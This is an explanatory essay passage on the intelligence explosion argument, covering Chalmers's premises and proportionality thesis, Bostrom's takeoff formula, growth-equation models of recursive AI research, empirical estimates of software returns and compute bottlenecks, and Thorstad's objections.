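Chalmers also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to do it faster by planning. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, on a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone able to ask the question would live on one of those planets, so the fact that humans evolved is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers accepted in his reply to critics that such doubts left the evolutionary argument with a secondary role.

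The extension premise depends on how people create the first AI. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily refine the method to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, because making a copy more accurate only makes it more like the original brain. Chalmers's strongest argument for the first premise therefore relies on a method that does not by itself support the extension premise. He replied that large groups of fast-running emulations could help people find an extendible method. Machine learning and artificial evolution already seemed extendible to him, because programmers nearly always find ways to improve a program.

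Someone could still deny the extension premise, though not very plausibly, by claiming that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that human designers can match their own intelligence but not exceed it. The human brain had to evolve to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in food, but engineers face neither limit.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is the part of the argument that describes the explosion. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

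Let *D*(*x*) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence *x* can create. The thesis is that if *b* is greater than *a*, then *D*(*b*)/*D*(*a*) is at least *b*/*a*. Suppose human designers have intelligence 1 and can create a machine of intelligence 1.1. That machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its designers, so it can create a machine at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, with an intelligence of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. By the same reasoning, the *n*th generation of machines has an intelligence of at least 1.1 to the power *n*.

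Chalmers contrasted this with diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows both cases from the same starting point.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

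If the gains stay steady, intelligence passes 100 times the human level in the 49th generation, but if they halve with each generation, it never rises more than about 21.4% above the starting level. The first machine is the same in both cases, so we could not tell from building one AI+ which process was under way.

Slower diminishing returns can also prevent an explosion. If successive generations gain 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, intelligence eventually passes any level, but it takes more than 600 generations just to double. For anything like an explosion to happen, the gains have to hold up well for dozens of generations, though not forever. Chalmers likewise granted that the thesis only has to be true of one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

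The table has no dates because the thesis does not specify how long a generation lasts. Forty-nine generations would take about four years if each lasted a month, and almost a thousand years if each lasted twenty years. Chalmers expected short generations because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster hardware also drives the separate speed explosion.

His main evidence for the thesis was that small differences among people seem to produce very large differences in what they design. He noted that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of comparable importance. This shows that a modest advantage in ability can sometimes lead to a much greater achievement, but the thesis is about how intelligent the designed machine is, and Turing's achievement was a new kind of machine. Turing is also a single famous case from the early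 stage of a field, when large discoveries may have been easier to make. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objections are condensed in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, finds the argument from proportionality weak.

Another difficulty is that "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. The logarithms of the numbers in the second column would rank the machines in the same order, but each generation would then add the same fixed amount, and the percentage gains would shrink. Chalmers accepted this and limited the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence, which is a weak constraint for machines far beyond anything people have intuitions about.

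Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that does not use the word "intelligence". It needs an ability, *G*, such that systems with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*, and another ability, *H*, that people care about and that rises when *G* rises far enough. Programming skill might be *G*, and skill at science might be *H*. If a hundredfold increase in *H* required a thousandfold increase in *G*, and *G* grew by 10% a generation, the increase in *H* would take 73 generations instead of 49. This version shows that the explosion might be narrower than people imagine. Programs could become vastly better at writing programs without becoming much wiser, and Chalmers thought a link between *G* and skill at science was more plausible than a link between *G* and happiness.

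The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the third column of the table. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step in the series as being at least as large as the first. This makes his argument valid, but it doesn't show that any real machine could take such a step. He had two better replies. The first was that more intelligent systems would invent new methods as the old ones ran out, so the limits of any one method would matter less. The second was that even if better designs did run out, faster machines and more of them might be enough. A machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far more capable than people, even if its thoughts were no cleverer than theirs.

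A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by imagining a "superteacher", someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and every pupil is still limited by a human brain. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so any difference between them must come from facts about AI design, such as designers' freedom to change a machine's hardware and architecture as well as what it learns.

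Chalmers said the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces the sequence of generations with a rate:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The effort can come from outside, through programmers and money, or from the system itself. According to the reading notes *Timing and takeoff (75-80)*, resistance differs between routes to superintelligence and between the phases of each. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement if resistance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if resistance doubles too.

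Both columns of the table fit this formula if the machines do all the work, their effort is proportional to their intelligence, and every generation takes equally long. If resistance stays constant, every generation gains 10%. If resistance doubles each generation, each percentage gain is half the previous one. In Bostrom's version, the proportionality thesis therefore depends on whether the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

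Bostrom expected effort to rise a great deal. As a system approached human level, more people and money would flow into the project. The project would eventually reach what he called the crossover, the point where most of the effort comes from the system itself. From then on, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* explains, each improvement would also add to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom also thought that resistance might fall. A system that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb the whole internet, and one that ran on modest hardware could quickly move to far more. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out a slower transition.

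The formula is true by definition, so it cannot support this forecast without estimates of effort and resistance. Readers who discussed *Superintelligence 6* online found the estimates poorly supported. One argued that a machine able to read very fast would surely have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and that developers would already have bought plenty of cheap hardware if it helped. These gains would also happen only once, so they could produce a jump but not a continuing explosion. The same reader agreed that effort would rise as people became interested, but noted that this happens in many technologies without any one project outgrowing the rest of the world. Bostrom had not said how large the increase would be or where the crossover lay.

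Events have mostly supported the point about reading. Developers used enormous amounts of hardware to train large language models on a substantial part of the public web, well before anyone claimed that the models matched people in general ability. Another reader suggested that a system might suddenly gain the ability to use these resources. That is still possible, but the most obvious stores of text and computing power are no longer left untapped for the first human-level machine to use.

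### Progress since 2010

The equivalence premise has become much easier to accept. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that software was the main bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before 2040. Since then, neural networks have learned to hold conversations and write working programs. The Metaculus forecast for fully general AI is before 2040, and even the much later median date among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is very early by the standard of "within centuries".

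The route to AI has also turned out to be machine learning, so the first premise no longer depends so heavily on brain emulation. Today's systems do better than most people on some tasks and worse on others, which makes it hard to say when one is as intelligent as an average human. This may not matter much for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that the process could in principle start below human level, as long as a system was good enough at designing its successors.

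The extension premise has gained support too, because machine learning was one of the methods he expected to be extendible. In Go, for example, DeepMind's program AlphaGo first beat a professional player in October 2015, and by May 2017 an improved version had beaten the world's top-ranked player. The human level is not in itself a limit for programs. But Go games can be scored automatically, and a program can play itself millions of times. Going far beyond the best people may be harder in fields where only an expert can judge an answer and where systems learn largely from human writing.

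The amplification premise is still open. People designed AlphaGo's successors and did most of the design work behind the language models that followed. The success of these systems shows that human designers can keep improving AI, but the proportionality thesis is about what happens when the designers themselves become more intelligent. Companies also put far more money and computing power into each new generation, so in Bostrom's terms effort was rising quickly. Progress could have been steady under those conditions even if resistance was rising almost as fast. Testing the premise would require successive generations of AI systems that did much of the designing themselves, and a way to separate the effect of their intelligence from the effect of extra hardware.

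## What would make self-improvement keep speeding up?

Chalmers asked whether each generation of machines would improve on the last by as much as before, and Bostrom asked whether the effort to improve machines would grow faster than their resistance to improvement. Neither had the data to answer. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed the same question in growth equations and can try to estimate the terms from the history of research. In the simplest of these equations, whether improvement keeps speeding up depends on one exponent.

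### One equation, three outcomes

Let *A* be some measure of how capable AI systems are. If AI does the research, the rate at which *A* rises depends on how high *A* already is. The usual way to write this is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much faster research goes when the systems doing it improve. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2 if *r* is 1, by about 1.7 if *r* is 0.8, and by about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2.

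These look like small differences, but they lead to different kinds of growth. If *r* is 1 and *A* starts at 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, *A* = e^(*kt*). For any other value of *r*, it is

*A* = [1 + (1 − *r*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

When *r* is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and *A* rises as a power of time, so any exponential growth eventually overtakes it. When *r* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*k*), and *A* goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity. The table shows all three cases for *k* = 0.7 a year.

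| Year | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 411 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 7.14 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| 10 | 80 | 1,097 | none |

After one year the three cases differ by about 10%, too little to measure reliably in AI research. By year five the largest is nearly thirty times the smallest. The gap comes from changes in the doubling time. With *r* at 1.2, the first doubling takes eleven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 7.1 years. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so growth slows but doesn't stop, and *A* still rises eightyfold in ten years.

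Real research may not follow a power of *A*. Ord gives a test that works for any rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). Each small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), so adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the sum is infinite, there is no singularity. The sum is infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, which produces the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil favoured. This rule could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of its colleagues. But this case is narrow, and a little duplicated work could slow growth below this rate.

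### Where the exponent comes from

To say anything about *r*, researchers have borrowed a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ at 0.7, twice as many researchers get only about 1.6 times as much done. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.4, but the rate would have to double to keep percentage growth steady. In this model, technology therefore grows exponentially only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

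AI changes the model by making *L* depend on *A*. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let *A* be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they supply for each unit of computing power. If the lab devotes computing power *C* to this work, then *L* = *CA*. Substituting that into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* is constant, this becomes the first equation, with *r* equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives the right-hand column of the table and a β of 0.9 gives the left-hand one.

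The derivation gets this result by making *A* a measure of efficiency, and Ord points out that it therefore describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. A lab could run more and more copies of the same researcher, but none would be smarter than the first. Ord regards this as a rough lower bound, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

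The derivation also assumes that no human researchers are left. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving technology two effects. Efficiency gains increase the research that each unit of computing power supplies, and capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks in this model are complements, so plenty of work on one task cannot easily make up for too little on another. If people still had to choose which experiments to run, a lab with a million times as many automated programmers would still have to wait for those choices. The efficiency loop therefore depends on the capability loop to automate such tasks.

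*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that covers any number of loops. It uses elasticities, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. The paper multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the products. Progress accelerates without further outside help if the sum is greater than 1. In the model above, *A* affects its own improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through AI labour, with an elasticity of λ, so λ must again exceed β.

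This version has the advantage of letting the elasticities change, so an acceleration might begin, continue for a while and then end when computing power or data became scarce. Or it might not begin at all, even after AI took over all the research, although Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop inside AI companies has about three-fifths of the strength needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loop has been getting stronger.

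### Estimating the returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known attempt to find out whether software progress would keep speeding up, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI systems can do every task in AI research, and that the supply of computer hardware then stops growing. Any further progress would have to come from better software, which a company can use almost at once, without waiting for new factories.

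They explain the idea with an imaginary lab where AI researchers write papers. One AI writes 1 paper a month, and the first 2 papers make it possible to run 2 AIs on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the growing team needs 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, so progress slows down. But if successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the team needs 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1. Although research becomes harder in both cases, in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If that pattern continued, the number of AIs would mathematically reach infinity after 8 months.

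They try to measure how many times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Eth and Davidson call this number *r*, but I use *R* to avoid confusion with the exponent in the growth equation. In Jones's terms, *R* is λ/β. Both *R* and the exponent pass 1 when λ passes β, but otherwise they differ. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *R* is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. An *R* of 3 corresponds to an exponent of at most 1.67.

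Analysts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already estimated *R* for several kinds of software. For image recognition, they compared the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates and added their own cruder estimate for algorithms in general.

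| Field | Central estimate of *R* | Main weakness as a guide to modern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Measures the cost of training systems, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data a system needs, not computing power |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Rarely uses deep learning |
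| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Rarely uses deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Divides 28% yearly progress by a guess of 7% growth in effort |

The image recognition estimate of *R* is the most relevant, and its range includes values above and below 1. It is based on the compute needed to train models, but the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run them, which limits how many AI researchers a lab can run. Using training compute instead is probably not a serious error, because an earlier OpenAI study of image recognition found that the two fell at nearly the same rate, halving every 15 and 16 months. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that *R* was at least as high for large language models.

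Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures to make a forecast. They thought that improvements made after the main training run might as much as double *R*, and that including software that gives AI new abilities, as well as software that reduces the computing power needed for existing ones, might double it again. Their best guess was then roughly 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power and researchers in their scenario would not. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at between 30% and 60%.

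That wide range is appropriate because each adjustment is a judgement about a factor of two or so, which is enough to move the image recognition estimate across the threshold. The data show that software research has had fairly high returns, probably close to the level an explosion would need, but they don't support a much more specific conclusion.

Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are somewhat higher, with central values of *R* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If *R* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The agreement with the earlier figures is weaker evidence than it looks, since Ho also worked on Epoch's estimates, and Eth and Davidson are among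 those who now cite the new ones. All these studies are also limited by their reliance on data from years when computing power was growing quickly.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. If a lab had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of computers, most of the new researchers might have nothing to run their experiments on. Or they might design much better experiments, or learn the same things from smaller ones. How much an explosion in software alone could achieve depends largely on which of these is closer to the truth.

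Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, research labour and computing power are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies:

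- If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the same as before: λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ first has to be multiplied by the weight of labour in research. With λ at 0.7, β at 0.5 and a weight of one half, 0.35 is less than 0.5, and a process that would have exploded slows down.
- If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing. An explosion would require β to be negative, so that ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. A fixed number of human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

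Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. A firm that can easily replace one input with another will buy much more of whichever becomes relatively cheap. Computing power became far cheaper compared with researchers' wages in those years, and the labs used far more of it per employee. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, and an intelligence explosion remains possible.

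They then tried a second version that counts experiments instead of computing power. The largest training runs grew enormously in the same decade, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the latest model, its price rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10 with this version. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

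The two versions therefore give opposite answers from the same data, and neither is very secure. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the first answer, but it changed it completely. The first estimate was also less stable than the second, dropping to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved the estimate from above 1 to slightly below it, and 1 is the dividing line in their own theory.

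The second version has a deeper problem with its data. Labs do not publish how much computing power they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant throughout their data, so it is hard to estimate how labs trade experiments against people. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

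The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If a researcher could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could do research that once took a data centre. In the second version, however, the same improvements also make the best models more powerful. Tests on a laptop-sized system may then reveal little about the systems a lab wants to build next, and the number of tests at the frontier stays the same.

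Extrapolation could get around this, but only if it kept improving. If researchers can predict how an idea will work at full scale from an experiment a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a one-time gain like this, however large, leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the frontier moved further from that scale. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works and that further research could plausibly improve it, but they still describe the evidence on computing power as mixed.

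Fixed hardware might slow progress even if experiments still needed little computing power. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers design algorithms at a scale nobody had tried before, where there were easy discoveries to make. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers confined to one scale could run out of easy discoveries sooner than the historical figures suggest.

### The time each round takes

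AI improves in rounds, because someone has to find a better method, train a system with it and deploy that system before it can contribute to the next round. The equations so far instead treat improvement as continuous, as if every small software advance immediately made all the AI researchers slightly better. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and his main result is that a finite-time singularity depends more on the generation time than on how much each round achieves.

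Under the rule d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with *A* starting at 1, *A* reaches infinity at *t* = 1 if time is continuous. Suppose instead that improvement happens in rounds lasting one unit of time, and *A* grows by *A*² at the end of each. The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. The same is true of any rule that adds a finite amount each round, as long as the length of a round stays fixed.

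Solomonoff's speed explosion avoids the difficulty because its rounds get shorter. Each round doubles computer speed, just as the first did, but the rounds last two years, one year, half a year and so on. Infinitely many doublings are therefore complete by year four, which makes the speed infinite.

Ord turned this into a theorem. A singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. He named the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.

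A singularity requires the time per round of self-improvement to approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, then a thousand rounds take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. The total grows without limit, so there is never a singularity. If the times are instead 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into less than twenty months. Moravec found the same dividing line in Solomonoff's model, where a singularity occurs if machine speed rises with the square of the number of rounds, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

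The condition on improvements is much easier to meet. It is enough for every round to add the same amount to *A*, or even for the additions to shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. But both conditions must be met. A system that improved by a greater factor every round would still not reach a singularity if its rounds could not become short enough.

Solomonoff's result depends on the rounds continuing to get shorter. Suppose instead that no round can take less than a quarter of a year, perhaps because it takes that long to build and test new machines. The first four doublings still finish at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The fifth takes a quarter of a year instead of an eighth, so it finishes at year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas in the original model they would be infinitely fast by that date.

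Such a floor seems very likely. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for leading AI systems can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run after full automation took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, the lab could complete any number of runs within 20 months. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. In a model of Davidson's, it at most roughly triples the time needed to reach strongly superhuman AI.

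This is a good answer to whether progress could become very fast, but it is less convincing as a path to a singularity, because the runs would have to keep getting shorter forever. Ord expects them to reach a minimum length that further research cannot reduce. Other rounds of improvement are much quicker, since an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds. But these tools are a small part of what makes a system good at research, and improvements to them would probably run out unless the underlying model improved too. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

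### Fast growth without a singularity

A floor on the generation time keeps speed from becoming infinite, but growth can still be extremely fast. In the example with a floor of a quarter of a year, speed keeps doubling four times a year after year four. It reaches 512 times the starting level by year five and more than 500 million times by year ten. Physical limits would have to stop this growth before long, but they would also have to stop the version that goes to infinity.

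Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible for AI. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it nears some ceiling and levels off. Growth is faster than exponential only during the second stage, and someone measuring it then might easily conclude that a singularity was coming.

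Measurements of AI progress as it speeds up could not settle whether it will reach a singularity. Suppose an index of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate means that the elasticity *r* is above 1, so growth is hyperbolic. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month, the index would never reach infinity. Whether a process has a singularity depends on its whole future course, so an *r* above 1 today is only limited evidence for one. It would be at least as informative to know how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they can fall.

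The choice of index also matters, as it did for Chalmers's percentage gains in intelligence. Chess programs improve roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their progress on the underlying scale is roughly exponential. But Ord shows that taking logarithms cannot create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

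Converting one measure into another can also remove a singularity. If a machine's average time between mistakes rises towards infinity on a particular date, its success rate reaches 100% that day. Ord notes that an index published by the evaluation group METR could behave in much the same way. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with about a 50% success rate. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

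Progress could also become very fast even if each doubling took longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that if fully automated research began with software doubling in a month and *R* was only 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software and hardware combined. They estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model could soon run many millions of copies of it, so the research workforce would be enormous from the start, even if it then grew slowly.

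The simplest speedup involves no feedback. If AI made research ten times as fast and the gain stopped there, progress would follow the same course, but each year would bring what would otherwise have taken a decade. Governments and safety researchers would have about five weeks to respond to advances that now take a year.

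## What are the main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion?

Many critics of the singularity thesis argue that machines will not match human intelligence for a very long time, if ever. Chalmers counted about seven commentaries, of the 26 on his 2010 paper, that rejected the thesis outright, and only three of those engaged with his argument in detail. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. The table lists these reasons with three objections from other writers.

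| Objection | What it would rule out | Effect of later AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Such fast growth needs very strong evidence | Nothing by itself, but it raises the standard of proof | Little change |
| Ideas get harder to find | Any explosion, if difficulty rises faster than research effort | Unsettled |
| Bottlenecks hold back the whole process | Very high speeds | Unsettled |
| Physics and resources set limits | Growth beyond some unknown height | Little change |
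| Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs | High speeds and great heights | Somewhat weaker |
| Minds are too complex to understand soon | An early start | Much weaker |
| Intelligence depends on surroundings and society | An explosion inside one isolated machine | Somewhat weaker |
| Intelligence is not a single quantity | The usual wording of the argument | Little change |

### The burden of proof

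Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before considering the evidence, and he thinks the growth rates in the singularity thesis qualify. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, since at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume faster than exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

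Hanson had the opposite complaint about Chalmers's version, that it was too weak to be significant. He argued that intelligence would eventually reach very high levels anyway, because average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture also makes societies more capable. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. Thorstad's and Hanson's complaints concern different speeds, and the burden of proof Thorstad describes is much heavier for Bostrom's 18 months than for Chalmers's "within centuries".

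Some critics add that an explosion should have begun by now. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that no AI system had achieved sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. But Good's explosion starts only when machines become better designers than people, so believers and sceptics would both expect to see no sustained self-improvement before then. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose steeply. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast the systems are improving.

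### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish that are near the surface and easy to fool are caught first, leaving the deep and wary ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

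His evidence from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured how much research it took to keep various industries improving. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the yearly fall in research productivity at about 6.8%. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline everywhere they looked. Growth had stayed steady only because companies and governments kept putting more effort into research.

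An explosion can happen even if research gets harder, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's figures for chips cover 1971 to 2014, long enough for density to double 21 or 22 times, so the research effort needed rose by only about 14% per doubling. People supplied that extra effort. If chips did the research instead, and doubling their density doubled the research effort, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. In Eth and Davidson's terms, the returns to chip research, *R*, were about 5, and anything above 1 is enough for an explosion.

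No chip industry could behave like this, because factories take years to build and doubling the number of transistors does not double the number of good ideas. But the calculation shows that progress in chips would have sped up if each doubling of density had added more than about 14% to the research effort, and slowed down otherwise. Bloom's figures therefore count against an explosion only if machines would add to the research effort more slowly than research got harder. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that, because chips had already become about 32 million times as dense, it is unsurprising that doubling their density again took many more people than the first doubling did.

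Thorstad grants that AI researchers would be good at holding large amounts of knowledge, but he argues that new ideas would still get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but growth in the research workforce also compounds.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the history of research is a poor guide because the researchers' brains stayed the same. He looked for evidence about better brains in human evolution, where our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. If each increase had brought much less benefit than the last, natural selection should have stopped favouring larger brains much earlier. This is reasonable evidence that greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits, at least up to the human level.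 But it is little evidence about whether a more intelligent designer can produce a more intelligent successor, since our ancestors did not design their children's brains.

Difficulty might also rise much faster in AI than in chipmaking. The essayist Gwern quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. Naam calculated that, on this assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

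Naam's figure of 70% wrongly assumes that designers can only match their own intelligence, although the team in his example has just built something twice as intelligent as itself. If designers at level 1 can reach level 2, the same square law lets the machine at level 2 reach 2.83. The next machines reach 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones approach but never pass 4, or four times the original team's intelligence. The machines do get better, but there is still no explosion.

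### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part allows. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues: if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. AI development also requires mining, factories, specialized machinery and power stations. Thorstad thinks people could speed up many of these but finds it implausible that all of them would become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

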